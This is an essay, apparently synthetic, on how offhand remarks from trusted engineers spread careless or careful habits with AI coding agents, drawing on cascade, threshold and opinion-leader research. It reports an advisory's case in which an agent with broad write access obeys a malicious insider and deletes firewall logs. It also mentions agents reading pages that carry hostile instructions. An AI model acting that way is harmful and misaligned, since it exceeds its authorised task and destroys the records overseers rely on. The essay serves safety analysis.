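# How informal expert signals spread AI risk norms through organisations

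## Informal expert signals, norms and the choices people make about AI agents

People in organisations learn how carefully to use a technology partly from written rules and partly from colleagues whose judgement they trust. Those colleagues teach mostly without meaning to, through passing remarks, visible habits and reactions to other people's work. An informal expert signal is a remark, example or reaction that comes from someone trusted for their competence, outside formal instruction, and that others treat as guidance. Such signals matter for AI agents because much of the safe use of agents depends on settings that individual employees choose.

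Suppose a respected senior engineer is sharing her screen on a team call about a slow database. In another window, an AI coding agent is editing files and running commands. She notices people watching it, says "I just let it run without asking me", and goes back to the database.

A junior colleague on the call may draw several conclusions from that. He may think that people here usually run agents this way. He has seen only one person do it, but she is good at her job and sounded casual, and people rarely sound casual about something unusual. He may also conclude that the team approves, since nobody objected when she said it. And he may conclude that the danger is small, because she knows how systems break and he would expect her to worry if it were risky.

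Any of these inferences could be wrong. Everyone else on the call may approve each action by hand and see no reason to mention it, or they may have stayed silent only because they wanted to get back to the database. The inference about risk is the most tempting but the least reliable, because it depends on facts about her set-up that she left out.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows how much a remark like this can leave out. Anthropic documents several permission modes for it. In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks for a person's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder freely, and the user reads the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the person and blocks risky ones, such as releasing code to live systems or deleting cloud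 storage in bulk. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic tells users to keep it to isolated environments without internet access. Auto-approve covers all of these except Manual mode, because it means any setting under which an agent acts without asking a person about each action.

On recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting, so the senior engineer may have meant the default. Her eight words would also fit bypass mode, whether in a sealed environment that holds nothing of value or on a laptop with the passwords to the live systems on it.

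The junior colleague has to guess which, and he may not see anything in the interface that shows he is wrong. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility. It saves the answer and doesn't show the warning again. If the senior engineer uses bypass mode, she accepted the warning long ago, so nobody watching her screen will see it.

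### Norms, expertise and rank

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe others in their group do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe others in their group approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that the two should be kept separate because they influence people for different reasons. People follow descriptive norms because what most others do seems like evidence of what works, and copying it is easier than working it out themselves. They follow injunctive norms because they expect social reward or punishment. The two are easy to confuse because groups mostly do what they approve of.

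What people think others do with agents can differ from what they think others approve of. A team may believe that everybody lets agents run unsupervised and also that the security department would be appalled. Both norms are beliefs, and a whole team can be wrong about what its own members do or approve of. Cialdini and his co-authors add that a norm steers behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it. An offhand comment from a respected expert does that very well.

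An opinion leader is someone whose judgement peers seek out and follow, with or without formal rank. The idea comes from Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard work on how new practices spread. Weiner, Meza and colleagues, who study how health care takes up new practices, treat informality as the core of opinion leadership in *Changing hearts and minds* (2024). They describe influence through unplanned conversations, word of mouth and talk in hallways. A respected doctor who gives a lecture draws on the same credibility, but by their account she is then teaching, which is a different method of influence. By that standard, an engineer's passing remark about agent safety is an informal expert signal, but a talk on the subject that her manager asked her to give is not.

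Weiner and colleagues, following Rogers, also explain why an informal conversation can influence people more than a lecture. A summary of evidence describes what a practice does in general, but people want to know what it will do in their own situation. A colleague who works on the same code can answer that from experience. But opinion leaders keep their standing partly by conforming to local norms. An engineer whom everyone respects probably does more or less what the team already finds acceptable, so her remark may reinforce an existing habit more often than it starts a new one.

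Expertise differs from rank and popularity, though one person can have all three. Expertise means being good at the thing in question, rank is the power to give orders and decide on promotions, and popularity means being liked by many people. *Measurement of a model of implementation for health care* reports that writers use "expert opinion leader", "peer opinion leader" and "change agent" interchangeably and inconsistently. The usual way to find a peer opinion leader is to ask people whom they go to for information and advice on a given topic. Asking whom they have lunch with would produce a different list, and so would using the organisation chart.

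A senior engineer may be the person to ask about databases but have no special knowledge of what happens when an agent reads a web page that contains hostile instructions. Her colleagues may follow her on agents anyway, because people tend to copy those they respect even in matters outside their proven skill. Researchers call this tendency prestige bias.

Safety culture means the lasting values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Interest in it grew rapidly after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, when international agencies named poor safety culture as a main cause. Safety climate means employees' shared perception, at a given time, of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with speed or cost. Washburn's *Measuring and Promoting Safety Culture*, a literature review for the National Safety Council in the United States, describes climate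 as a snapshot of culture. For example, a plant with sound values can have a worse climate for a month if it falls behind on its orders and somebody asks a worker to skip scheduled maintenance.

Researchers usually study culture through observation and interviews, and climate through questionnaires, as Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) explain. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and according to Washburn, most studies that set out to change safety culture worked on climate. Climate is also closely related to norms, and Griffin and Curcuruto define safety climate as a normative influence that works through how people make sense of what they see around them.

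### What an AI agent is, and what people decide about it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using online services. A system that drafts an email, looks up the address and sends it is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the email is not. There is no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but definitions commonly include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user sets.

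IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. A phrase like "I let it run" doesn't separate the two. An agent that can only read one database but chooses its own steps has plenty of autonomy and little power to do harm. IMDA also grades human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant steps such as writing to a database, or only critical ones such as deleting it, or may watch and perhaps audit the record later.

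Somebody has to settle the following matters whenever a person puts an agent to work, and often that somebody is the user, going by what seems normal:

1. How much the agent may do unasked. There is a wide middle ground between approving each command and leaving a task to run overnight. Some of it is weaker than it sounds. A user in auto mode can tell Claude Code not to push any code, and the automated check will enforce that, but Anthropic warns that the instruction can vanish when the software condenses a long conversation. A written deny rule does not vanish.
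2. Which credentials and data it can reach. The convenient course is to give an agent one's own logins. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an agent with broad write access for installing security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. It does both.
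3. Whether it runs in an isolated environment, or sandbox, where its mistakes cannot reach anything else. Anthropic's engineers call this safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and network access breaks the isolation. People therefore have an honest reason to skip it.
4. Who reads its output. Someone may read every line, or skim it, or trust the automated tests, or do nothing. IMDA worries about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's work too readily, and suggests that organisations track how often people overrule their agents and how long they take to respond.
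5. Whether anyone reports mishaps. An agent deletes a folder, the user restores it from a backup, and that can easily be the end of it. Washburn notes that people report less when they expect management to do nothing, and that they need to feel safe from retribution. With agents the user may be the only witness: the Australian Signals Directorate points out that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the logs can look legitimate.

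A shared screen shows the loose part of a careful person's practice but hides much of the careful part, so an honest expert can teach carelessness by accident. Everyone on the call could see that the agent ran without stopping, but not whether it was in a sandbox, which passwords it held, or whether the engineer would spend the next hour reading what it had written. Experts also spread caution, and a remark like "I never let it near customer data" is just as quick to make.

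### Three research traditions

Research on the diffusion of innovations studies how a new practice spreads through a group, and why some people adopt it early and others late or never. The field distinguishes diffusion, which is passive spread, from dissemination, which is active persuasion. *Nursing innovation* traces this distinction to a 2004 review by Greenhalgh and colleagues, and *A qualitative study of the dissemination and diffusion of innovations*, on health districts in South Africa, places the two at opposite ends of a continuum. The engineer's aside sits near the passive end. Researchers in this field usually measure adoption and generally assume that the practice is worth adopting. This approach fits AI risk norms poorly, because a bad shortcut can spread the same way and most evidence on AI measures whether people use a tool, not whether they use it safely.

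Researchers on safety culture and climate study what workers believe their employer's real priorities are, and whether that belief affects how safely they behave. The field developed in factories, hospitals, mines and power plants, where injuries are visible and recorded. A password leaked by an AI agent, by contrast, may go unnoticed for months.

Psychologists, economists and anthropologists who study social learning ask whom people copy, when they copy instead of working things out for themselves, and how many others they need to see first. Some behaviours spread by complex contagion, meaning that people adopt them only after seeing several others do so. Much of the field evidence comes from schools and villages. Researchers still have difficulty separating influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. Two engineers who sit together and both auto-approve everything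 their AI agents do may never have influenced each other.

### Why a written policy may not settle the matter

A formal policy is a written rule that an organisation has adopted and can enforce. Surveys of AI at work suggest that staff often do not know such a policy exists, in which case it cannot guide them.

Formal guidance on AI agents can be too vague to apply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether tidying up a test database is low-risk depends on whether somebody once copied real customer records into it, and a junior employee will probably ask a colleague about that before checking a policy. Rules about agents also become outdated quickly. An employer's instruction to keep Claude Code's default settings would have required human approval of most actions under older versions, but under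 current versions the same instruction would leave approval to an automated check.

Daily practice can also contradict formal rules. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) starts from the observation that employees face many policies, some of them inconsistent, and make sense of them by looking for the pattern in what managers do. A single procedure cannot show whether safety takes priority over speed, but if a supervisor regularly tells workers to ignore certain safety steps when production falls behind, they conclude that the company rewards speed, whatever it has declared. The supervisor's praise or criticism reinforces this lesson because it comes every day, while a pay review comes once a year. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety at work, a safety policy seldom achieves anything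 without systems to put it into practice.

The argument doesn't fully cover the shared-screen example, because Zohar and Luria write about supervisors, who hold rank and give praise, and the senior engineer may supervise nobody. Whether a respected peer can change behaviour in the same way is a separate empirical question.

Written rules still matter. In Zohar and Luria's model, company policy limits how far supervisors can improvise, and detailed procedures for routine work narrow those limits further. Zohar and Luria contrast production-line workers, who meet few surprises, with maintenance workers, who meet many. Working with an agent looks much more like maintenance, because the tasks vary, the tool changes from month to month, and the written rules leave a lot of room for the person on the screen to influence how the work is done.

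## Theories of how one person's remark becomes a group's habit

After the call, the junior colleague may switch his own agent to auto-approve, and the rest of the team may or may not follow him. Researchers in several fields have theories about what happens next, most of them developed with voters, farmers, doctors or shoppers in mind. In all of them, people copy each other. They differ on whom people copy, how many others have to go first, and whether talk is enough. The best way to spread a careful habit and stop a careless one depends on which theory holds.

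### Opinion leaders as go-betweens

When Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied the American presidential election of 1940, they found that other people swayed voters even more than the mass media did. They explained this with what became known as the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less attentive people. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz then asked women in Decatur, Illinois, who influenced them on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Opinion leaders differed by subject, and young women, for instance, led older women on fashion. According to *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), successive studies largely confirmed the hypothesis but refined it a good deal, finding that opinion leaders followed the media more closely than their neighbours but also took most of their cues from other people. Katz (2015) observed in *Where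 Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* that the idea was still on the agenda of media research seventy years later.

In a two-step flow, a senior engineer reads the documentation and security advisories for an AI agent, and most of her team learns about them through her. She could mention bypass mode in an eight-word remark on a call and leave out Anthropic's warning to use it only in isolated environments.

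Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, point out that Katz and Lazarsfeld used "opinion leader" to mean a person likely to influence others in their immediate surroundings, whether or not they were known more widely. Claims about whole populations came later. Everett Rogers, for example, argued that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then fast, because it speeds up once opinion leaders adopt a practice and talk about it. Watts and Dodds object that S-shaped curves don't require opinion leaders, since a standard marketing model produces them in a population where everybody is identical. So if a company plots how many of its engineers auto-approve each month and sees an S-shaped curve, it can't tell from the curve whether respected engineers were behind it.

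The two-step flow also leaves open why a follower follows.

### Copying people who seem to know

In *Social Learning Theory* (1977), the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people pick up behaviour by watching others, without trying it themselves or being rewarded for it. To copy the behaviour, they have to notice it, remember it, be able to do it and have a reason to. Much of that reason comes from what happens to the person they watch. When somebody breaks a rule and gets away with it, observers become more willing to break it too, which Bandura called disinhibition.

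The junior colleague has watched an agent run unsupervised while nobody objected and nothing broke. If the agent does some damage that evening, he won't learn from it because he won't be there to see it. The reliability of observational learning depends on which consequences people see, and with agents they mostly see runs that go well.

Observers often cannot tell whether a course of action is wise. Bandura wrote that they then rely on outward cues such as age, manner of speech, symbols of success and signs of expertise. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White built a fuller theory to explain prestige bias, the tendency to copy prestigious people. They separated prestige from dominance. People obey the dominant out of fear, and defer to the prestigious in order to stay close and learn. A newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can still see whom everyone else listens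 to, and can copy that person. Since it is hard to know which of a successful person's habits produce the success, the newcomer copies many of them.

Jiménez and Mesoudi's 2019 review found mixed evidence that people prefer to copy those with prestige. Some experiments show this preference and others do not, and people rely on prestige less when they can see for themselves who performs well. There is also some doubt about how far prestige in one subject carries over to another. When Chudek, Henrich and colleagues tested three- and four-year-olds in 2012, the children learned more readily from an adult whom bystanders had watched than from one whom bystanders had ignored. But an adult whom people had watched using tools gained influence over tool use and not over food. Adults at work may be more or less discriminating than these children. Similarity can also outweigh prestige. *Would I regret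 being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites research in which new employees sometimes conformed more to lower-ranking colleagues than to higher-ranking ones, because they saw the lower-ranking ones as more like themselves.

In 2009 Henrich added a theory of when people believe what they are told by someone they learn from. Making a claim takes little effort, and the speaker may want to mislead. Learners therefore look for what Henrich called credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who did not believe the claim. For example, someone who calls a mushroom safe is more convincing if they then eat it.

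When the senior engineer made the remark and ran the agent on the shared screen, she gave a weaker display than someone who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it. If the agent sits in a sealed environment, she risked nothing by letting it run. If it has access to customer data, most of the harm from a mishap would fall on the customers and the company. Either way, her conduct shows that she is comfortable, but it is much weaker evidence that she has reason to be. Caution can make a better display, because building a sandbox takes up a person's own time, but only if others see them do it.

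### An information cascade, step by step

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how groups can follow an early mover into a mistake even if everyone reasons well and nobody is biased towards prestige. This happens through an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own judgement.

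Suppose a team has to decide whether letting agents run unattended is good for its code. Before anyone looks into it, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each member then forms a private judgement that is right 70% of the time. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

1. The first person goes by her own judgement.
2. The second person can work out what the first one thought. If he agrees, he makes the same choice. If he disagrees, the two judgements cancel and he tosses a coin.
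3. Suppose the first two made the same choice and the third person disagrees with it. The second choice might have been a coin toss, so it is worth a little less than a full judgement, but the two together still outweigh hers. She should reckon the chance that they are right at about 57%, so she copies them.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied in any case, learns nothing from her choice, and faces the same decision that she did. He copies too, and so does everyone after him.

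If the first two people choose differently, the third is in the same position as the first. After two people, the team has settled on the right answer with probability 59.5%, on the wrong one with probability 19.5%, and is undecided with probability 21%. Each further pair of people divides the undecided teams in the same proportions, so eventually about 75% of teams settle on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one.

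Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying reduced the error rate by only five percentage points. If eleven members had instead judged independently and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 8% of the time. The team's knowledge went unused because, after the first few choices, nobody's behaviour revealed what they privately thought.

If the senior engineer goes first and is right about agents 85% of the time, a colleague whose own judgement points the other way should still put the chance that she is right at about 71%. He follows her, everyone after him does the same, and the whole team is wrong together 15% of the time.

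Each colleague does better by deferring to the expert, since he would be wrong twice as often if he relied on himself. But a team that defers to her is wrong nearly twice as often as the eleven independent voters, none of whom is an expert. The team would do better than those voters, and be wrong about 6% of the time, if ten colleagues wrote down their views before she spoke and her view counted for slightly more than two votes. When a team follows its expert into a mistake, nobody on it is working the careful way, so nobody is in a position to notice.

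Deferring to an expert helps a team only if she is a good deal better than her colleagues. If she is right 71% of the time and they are right 70%, they still defer to her, and the whole team is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% if it had no expert. On these numbers, she has to be right about 75% of the time for the team to break even. Her accuracy also has to be about agents in particular. If colleagues believe she is right 85% of the time because she is superb with databases, but she is no better than they are on agents, they will all follow her and be wrong together 30% of the time. Prestige bias makes that kind of mistake more likely.

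*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a voting order that stops junior members of a group from copying senior ones. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do, including those of the United States Navy. Another remedy is to let people see reasons as well as choices. In the version of the model where everyone can see everyone else's evidence, the group ends up almost certain to choose correctly. A colleague who says "I let it run, it's in a throwaway container with no passwords" gives listeners something to check against their own set-ups, unlike one who says only "I just let it run". Overconfident colleagues can also help, because they act on their own judgement when others would have copied, which gives the group another piece of evidence.

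Cascades break easily, because a thousand people may be following the judgement of two. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch mention a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could switch to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None of them planted it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Similarly, a single credible account of an agent wiping a disk could change a team's habits overnight. A cascade that follows a real expert is harder to break. If the expert is right 85% of the time and colleagues are right 70% of the time, one contrary public report as reliable as a colleague's judgement, combined with the listener's own doubts, still leaves a 51% chance that the expert is right.

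The cascade model is a simplification in which everyone wants the same thing and nobody minds being the odd one out. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede in a footnote that real first movers are rarely as decisive as those in the model. Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. Where people can adjust their behaviour finely, small adjustments keep revealing what they think, and the group keeps learning. Claude Code users choose from only a handful of permission modes. They can read an agent's output with any degree of care, but their colleagues can hardly see how closely they read.

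### The same remark in two teams

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) focuses on the differences between people, whereas the mathematics of cascades treats colleagues as interchangeable. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person joins in, which is the point where joining starts to do them more good than harm. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 that may or may not riot, but the model applies in the same way to a team of ten.

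A member's threshold is the number of colleagues who must auto-approve before that member does too. If the ten members each have a different threshold from 0 to 9, the senior engineer, with threshold 0, auto-approves regardless of what the others do, and her remark lets them know it. The person with threshold 1 now knows of one colleague who does it and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten auto-approve.

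Replacing the colleague whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the team's average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6. Everyone else stays the same, and the senior engineer makes the same remark. Two people would now join if they saw two others using auto-approve, but they see only one, so the team ends with one person on auto-approve.

An auditor who visited both teams would probably report that one was reckless and the other prudent apart from a single maverick, although the two teams are nearly identical. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members are like from what the group does. A manager who credited the second team's prudence to last month's security training would be making the same error.

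Trust can change how many people join. Granovetter modelled this by giving friends twice the weight of strangers. Suppose the two colleagues with threshold 2 each count the respected engineer as two people. They now join, the person with threshold 3 sees three users, and the stalled team grows to ten. But friendship did not reliably increase participation in Granovetter's simulations. In the crowd of 100 that had stalled at one rioter, it seldom brought the total above five or ten. In the crowd where everybody had rioted, it usually brought the total down to one, because friends who hold back also count double.

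Chance in hiring alone could produce large differences between teams. If the ten thresholds were equally common in a big company and teams of ten were drawn at random, about 35% of teams would have nobody with threshold 0, so nobody would start. Another 13% would have one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so the habit would stop at one person. Nearly half the teams would therefore have at most one person with the habit, even if every team had the same policy, training and software.

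This model assumes perfectly rigid thresholds, which real people don't have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people occasionally act before their threshold is met, or fail to act after it is. This made groups of 100 and 1,000 easier to predict, because sooner or later somebody acted early and kept the behaviour spreading where it would have stalled under rigid thresholds. Groups of ten stayed nearly as unpredictable as before. Most people work in teams of about that size, so a company might reasonably forecast how agent habits will develop overall and still have little idea what any one team will do.

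### One source or several

Granovetter's thresholds can be as low as one. Damon Centola and Michael Macy's *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) examines what changes when they are higher. In a simple contagion, such as a cold or a piece of news, contact with one carrier is enough. A contagion is complex if it takes contact with at least two. Hearing the same engineer say the same thing on three calls would not be enough, because all three exposures come from one source.

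They expect this pattern for behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial, and give four reasons. Some practices pay off only when others take part. An unfamiliar claim becomes more believable when different people make it. People feel entitled to do something once several others do it, whereas a lone adopter may look deviant. Excitement also builds when people are together.

Since Granovetter's earlier work, sociologists have valued weak ties, the casual acquaintances who link distant groups, because news crosses a company quickly through them. One acquaintance in another department is enough to pass on a story, but a complex contagion needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, enough ties between two groups that somebody in one can see several adopters in the other. Such bridges tend to consist of strong ties, according to *Complex contagions* (2022), a later review, which is why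 many innovations have spread from neighbour to neighbour. News of an agent tool could therefore reach every office in a week while habits of using it remained in a few teams.

Centola and Macy tested whether one highly respected person could have as much influence as several ordinary people. In a simulated population of 40,000, they gave 5,000 people enough status to convert all their neighbours single-handed, and lowered everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. Wide bridges were still needed. High-status people converted their own neighbours, but the spread stopped there because those converts' lowered influence left them less able to convert anyone further out. With many more high-status people, the spread came to resemble a simple contagion.

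It is unclear whether people pick up habits with AI agents from one colleague or need encouragement from several, and the answer may differ for careless and careful habits. Switching on auto-approve is risky, so in theory it should take encouragement from several people. But it takes a second, saves effort immediately and can be done without colleagues knowing, so a single casual remark may be enough permission. Running every agent in a sandbox takes time from the first day and can look fussy, so that habit may need support from several people. If so, an organisation would have to work harder to establish the careful habit. This is a guess from the theory, not a finding from measurements of agent users.

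Some researchers dispute the claim that long ties, which link distant parts of a network, slow the spread of behaviour that people normally adopt only after seeing it in several contacts. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), long ties speed up the spread of such behaviour if people sometimes adopt it without that reinforcement. Centola and Macy had also included chance in their model, but they found that long ties slowed the spread. The disagreement seems to depend on how often people adopt a behaviour after seeing it in just one contact, and for a given habit, researchers can learn that only by watching people adopt it.

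Watts and Dodds doubt that influential people are especially important in spreading a practice. They simulated 10,000 people, each of whom influences some randomly chosen others and adopts a practice once a large enough fraction of the people who influence them has done so. They called the 10% who influenced the most people "influentials", and compared what happened when an influential started a practice with what happened when an average person did.

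Watts and Dodds found that influentials, people who directly influence unusually many others, started only modestly larger cascades than average people did. In one typical case, influentials directly influenced twice as many people as average, yet their cascades were barely bigger. The density of connections in the network mattered far more. Almost nobody could set off a large cascade when people had too few ties for influence to spread, or so many contacts who had not adopted that a single adopter had no effect on them. Between those extremes, almost anybody could. The cascades grew as easily influenced people, who would adopt after seeing a single contact do so, influenced one another. These people were mostly not influentials.

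Watts and Dodds then changed the model to favour the traditional view, letting the most influential person reach about 40 times as many people as the average. These influentials mattered more, and at one edge of the range they set off cascades more than ten times the average size. But large cascades became harder to sustain, because the easily influenced majority now had less reach. When they sorted people into groups, much as a company does, influentials became less important, and in some settings they started smaller cascades than average people did.

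Watts and Dodds's simulations weaken the idea of an informal expert signal less than they first appear to, because an influential in them is somebody with many listeners, each of whom gives that person no more weight than anyone else. A senior engineer's power over her team comes from the weight that ten people give her, which is closer to Granovetter's model, where friends count double. Watts and Dodds accept that some people sway those around them but deny that this adds up to control over what a large population does, and they present their models as simplifications that leave room for influentials to matter. A team may well pick up its habits from its best engineer, but the simulations give a company little reason to expect that it can change 10,000 employees through its 50 most admired ones.

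### Where the predictions differ

The theories predict different effects when a second expert agrees with the first. In a cascade or under prestige bias, the first expert's remark moves the team and the second changes little, since everyone has already followed. In a complex contagion, the first remark appears to fail and most of the change follows the second. In that case, an organisation that tried one respected advocate for sandboxing, saw no change and gave up would have stopped too soon. Trials that recruit opinion leaders offer some evidence, but they usually supply several at once, which makes the effect of a second hard to isolate.

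The theories also differ on the roles of words and conduct. In the two-step flow, influence spreads through talk. For Henrich, talk persuades mainly when the speaker also acts on it at some personal sacrifice, so an engineer who praises manual approval while her own agent visibly runs unchecked should convince few people. Bandura would add that colleagues need to see the results of the conduct. In the cascade model, seeing what others do is enough to move people, but it can mislead them because it doesn't show the judgement behind the conduct. Words help in that model when they give a reason.

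In the basic cascade model, teams usually become uniform quickly, and in 79% of them everyone from the third person on is copying. In threshold models, the same remark can lead to anything from one person adopting the habit to the whole team doing so, and a survey of average attitudes beforehand would not predict the outcome. Complex contagion suggests that the habit will fill some close-knit teams and stop at their edges. A company that found this pattern could not infer the mechanism from it, because separate cascades in separate teams would look much the same, and so would homophily, if careful engineers prefer to work with other careful engineers.

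## Trials that recruited trusted colleagues to spread a practice

To test whether trusted people change a group's habits, researchers pick some hospitals, towns or villages at random, recruit influential people there, and compare the results with places where they recruited nobody. Random selection deals with homophily, because careful people who seek out careful company are equally likely to be in either group. None of these trials involved AI agents. Most measured whether people took up a recommended practice, and only a few could show whether harm fell.

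### Doctors who taught other doctors

In the 1980s a nationally endorsed Canadian statement called for fewer caesarean sections. When researchers surveyed obstetricians in Ontario, 87 to 94% had heard of it and more than 80% agreed with it. A third of the obstetricians and hospitals reported changing their practice. But hospital records showed that the caesarean rate had barely changed from its earlier upward trend.

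In 1991 Lomas and colleagues published a trial of two ways to get doctors to follow a guideline recommending that more women who had already had a caesarean attempt a vaginal birth. The trial covered 76 physicians in 16 community hospitals. One group received audit and feedback, meaning that their practice was measured and the results reported back to them. In another group, an opinion leader taught the other doctors. A control group got neither.

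After two years the researchers reviewed the charts of all 3,552 women. The doctors who received audit and feedback did no better than the control group. Among patients of doctors taught by an opinion leader, attempts at vaginal birth were 46% more common than in the control group, and vaginal births were 85% more common. These patients also spent less time in hospital, and the researchers found no harm attributable to the change.

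A dashboard that shows each team how often its members auto-approve would be a form of audit and feedback. In this trial, audit and feedback had no measurable effect, while recruiting a respected colleague had a large one. However, the trial divided only sixteen hospitals among three groups. Feedback from a supervisor is a separate question, which other trials have studied.

Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, has followed this research for two decades. Its 2019 review, *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues), found 24 randomised trials, all in high-income countries and 17 of them in hospitals. The practices targeted ranged from asthma care to the use of urinary catheters. In the 18 trials with comparable data on how often staff followed the recommended practice, the median improvement was 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results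 lay between 3.5 and 14.6 points.

These figures are adjusted risk differences. For example, if the share of patients getting the recommended treatment rose from 50% to 66% in hospitals with opinion leaders and from 48% to 53% in the others, the gap between the groups grew from 2 points to 13, and the adjusted risk difference is 11 points. About eleven more patients in every hundred got the treatment than would have without the opinion leaders. The 85% in the caesarean trial is a relative increase, which is a larger number than the risk difference for the same change. A rise from 10% of women to 18.5% is an 85% relative increase, but the risk difference is only 8.5 points.

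The 10.8 figure is also a median of medians. The reviewers took the middle result from each trial that measured several practices, then the middle result across all trials, so a trial with six hospitals counted as much as one with 37. They did this because the trials were too different to pool.

Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, which in their grading system means further research is likely to matter and may change the estimate. They marked it down because 13 of the 24 trials had a high or moderate risk of bias. Leaving those trials out did not change the median.

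Many trials combined opinion leaders with lectures, reminders or feedback, which makes it hard to tell what the leaders contributed. Five trials give the clearest evidence of their effect, because both groups got the same other measures and only one group also got opinion leaders. The median improvement in these trials was 7.1 points, ranging from 1.4 points worse to 19 points better. In five other trials, which compared opinion leaders alone with doing nothing, the median improvement was 9.15 points, ranging from 0.3 points worse to 15 points better. An organisation that copies the method can therefore expect a modest gain on average, but may get none.

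It is much less clear whether patients did better. Only three trials in the main comparison reported outcomes such as haemorrhage or the return of a cancer, and the reviewers rated that evidence as very low in certainty. Similarly, a company could count how many more engineers run their AI agents in a sandbox and still not know whether this had prevented any leaks.

Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998), one of the trials in the review, tested opinion leaders together with performance feedback in the care of heart attacks. The combination sped up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers, two beneficial treatments. The use of lidocaine, an outdated preventive drug, fell by about half, but it fell just as much in the hospitals without opinion leaders, so an organisation without that comparison could easily have credited the leaders with the drop. The leaders did not increase the use of clot-dissolving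 drugs in elderly patients, which work but carry more risk. Most of the eligible patients who did not receive them were over 85, had other severe illnesses or had arrived late, so their doctors may have had good reasons to hold back.

### A programme that worked in small American cities

The best-known attempt to spread caution through casual talk began in 1989 in gay bars in the American South, where the psychologist Jeffrey Kelly and colleagues tried to reduce the spread of HIV by recruiting popular men to recommend safer sex to their friends. In the first city, Biloxi, Mississippi, they asked bartenders to point out these men, according to *HIV Risk Behavior Reduction Following Intervention with Key Opinion Leaders of Population*, a summary by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

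The men attended four weekly 90-minute sessions, where they practised through role play. According to CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), each then agreed to have at least 14 conversations with peers, in which he corrected misconceptions and talked about how he kept himself safe, for instance by keeping condoms nearby. He wore a button with the project's logo so that people would ask about it.

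Three small cities in Mississippi and Louisiana went through the programme one after another, and risky sex declined in each. Kelly, Murphy and colleagues then reported a larger trial in *Randomised, controlled, community-level HIV-prevention intervention for sexual-risk behaviour among homosexual men* (1997). They trained popular men in four cities, and only put educational materials in the bars in four others. A year later, men in the first four cities reported having unprotected anal sex 0.59 times on average in the previous two months, down from 1.68, and using condoms on 66.8% of occasions, up from 44.7%. People may give survey answers they think researchers want to hear, but men also took more condoms from dispensers in the bars in those cities, which supports the reported change.

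The programme involved much more contact than one remark on a call. A later list of its core elements, in *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*, includes training 15% of the target population. If each trained man holds his 14 conversations with untrained men, each untrained man has about two and a half on average. The trained men's own improvement cannot explain the result. If they were 15% of those surveyed and had started out no riskier than the rest, giving up unprotected sex entirely would have lowered the average by only 15%, but it fell by 65%.

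However, the 1997 trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers planned for 16 cities but based the results on eight. Kalichman (2010) explains in *Social and Structural HIV Prevention in Alcohol-Serving Establishments* that in the other cities the programme had started as the season changed, which could have altered what happened in the bars. The researchers also left out men who were passing through or had an exclusive partner, which removed 32% of the first survey and 39% of the second. For these reasons the trial does not meet CDC's criteria for good evidence.

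### The same programme in five countries

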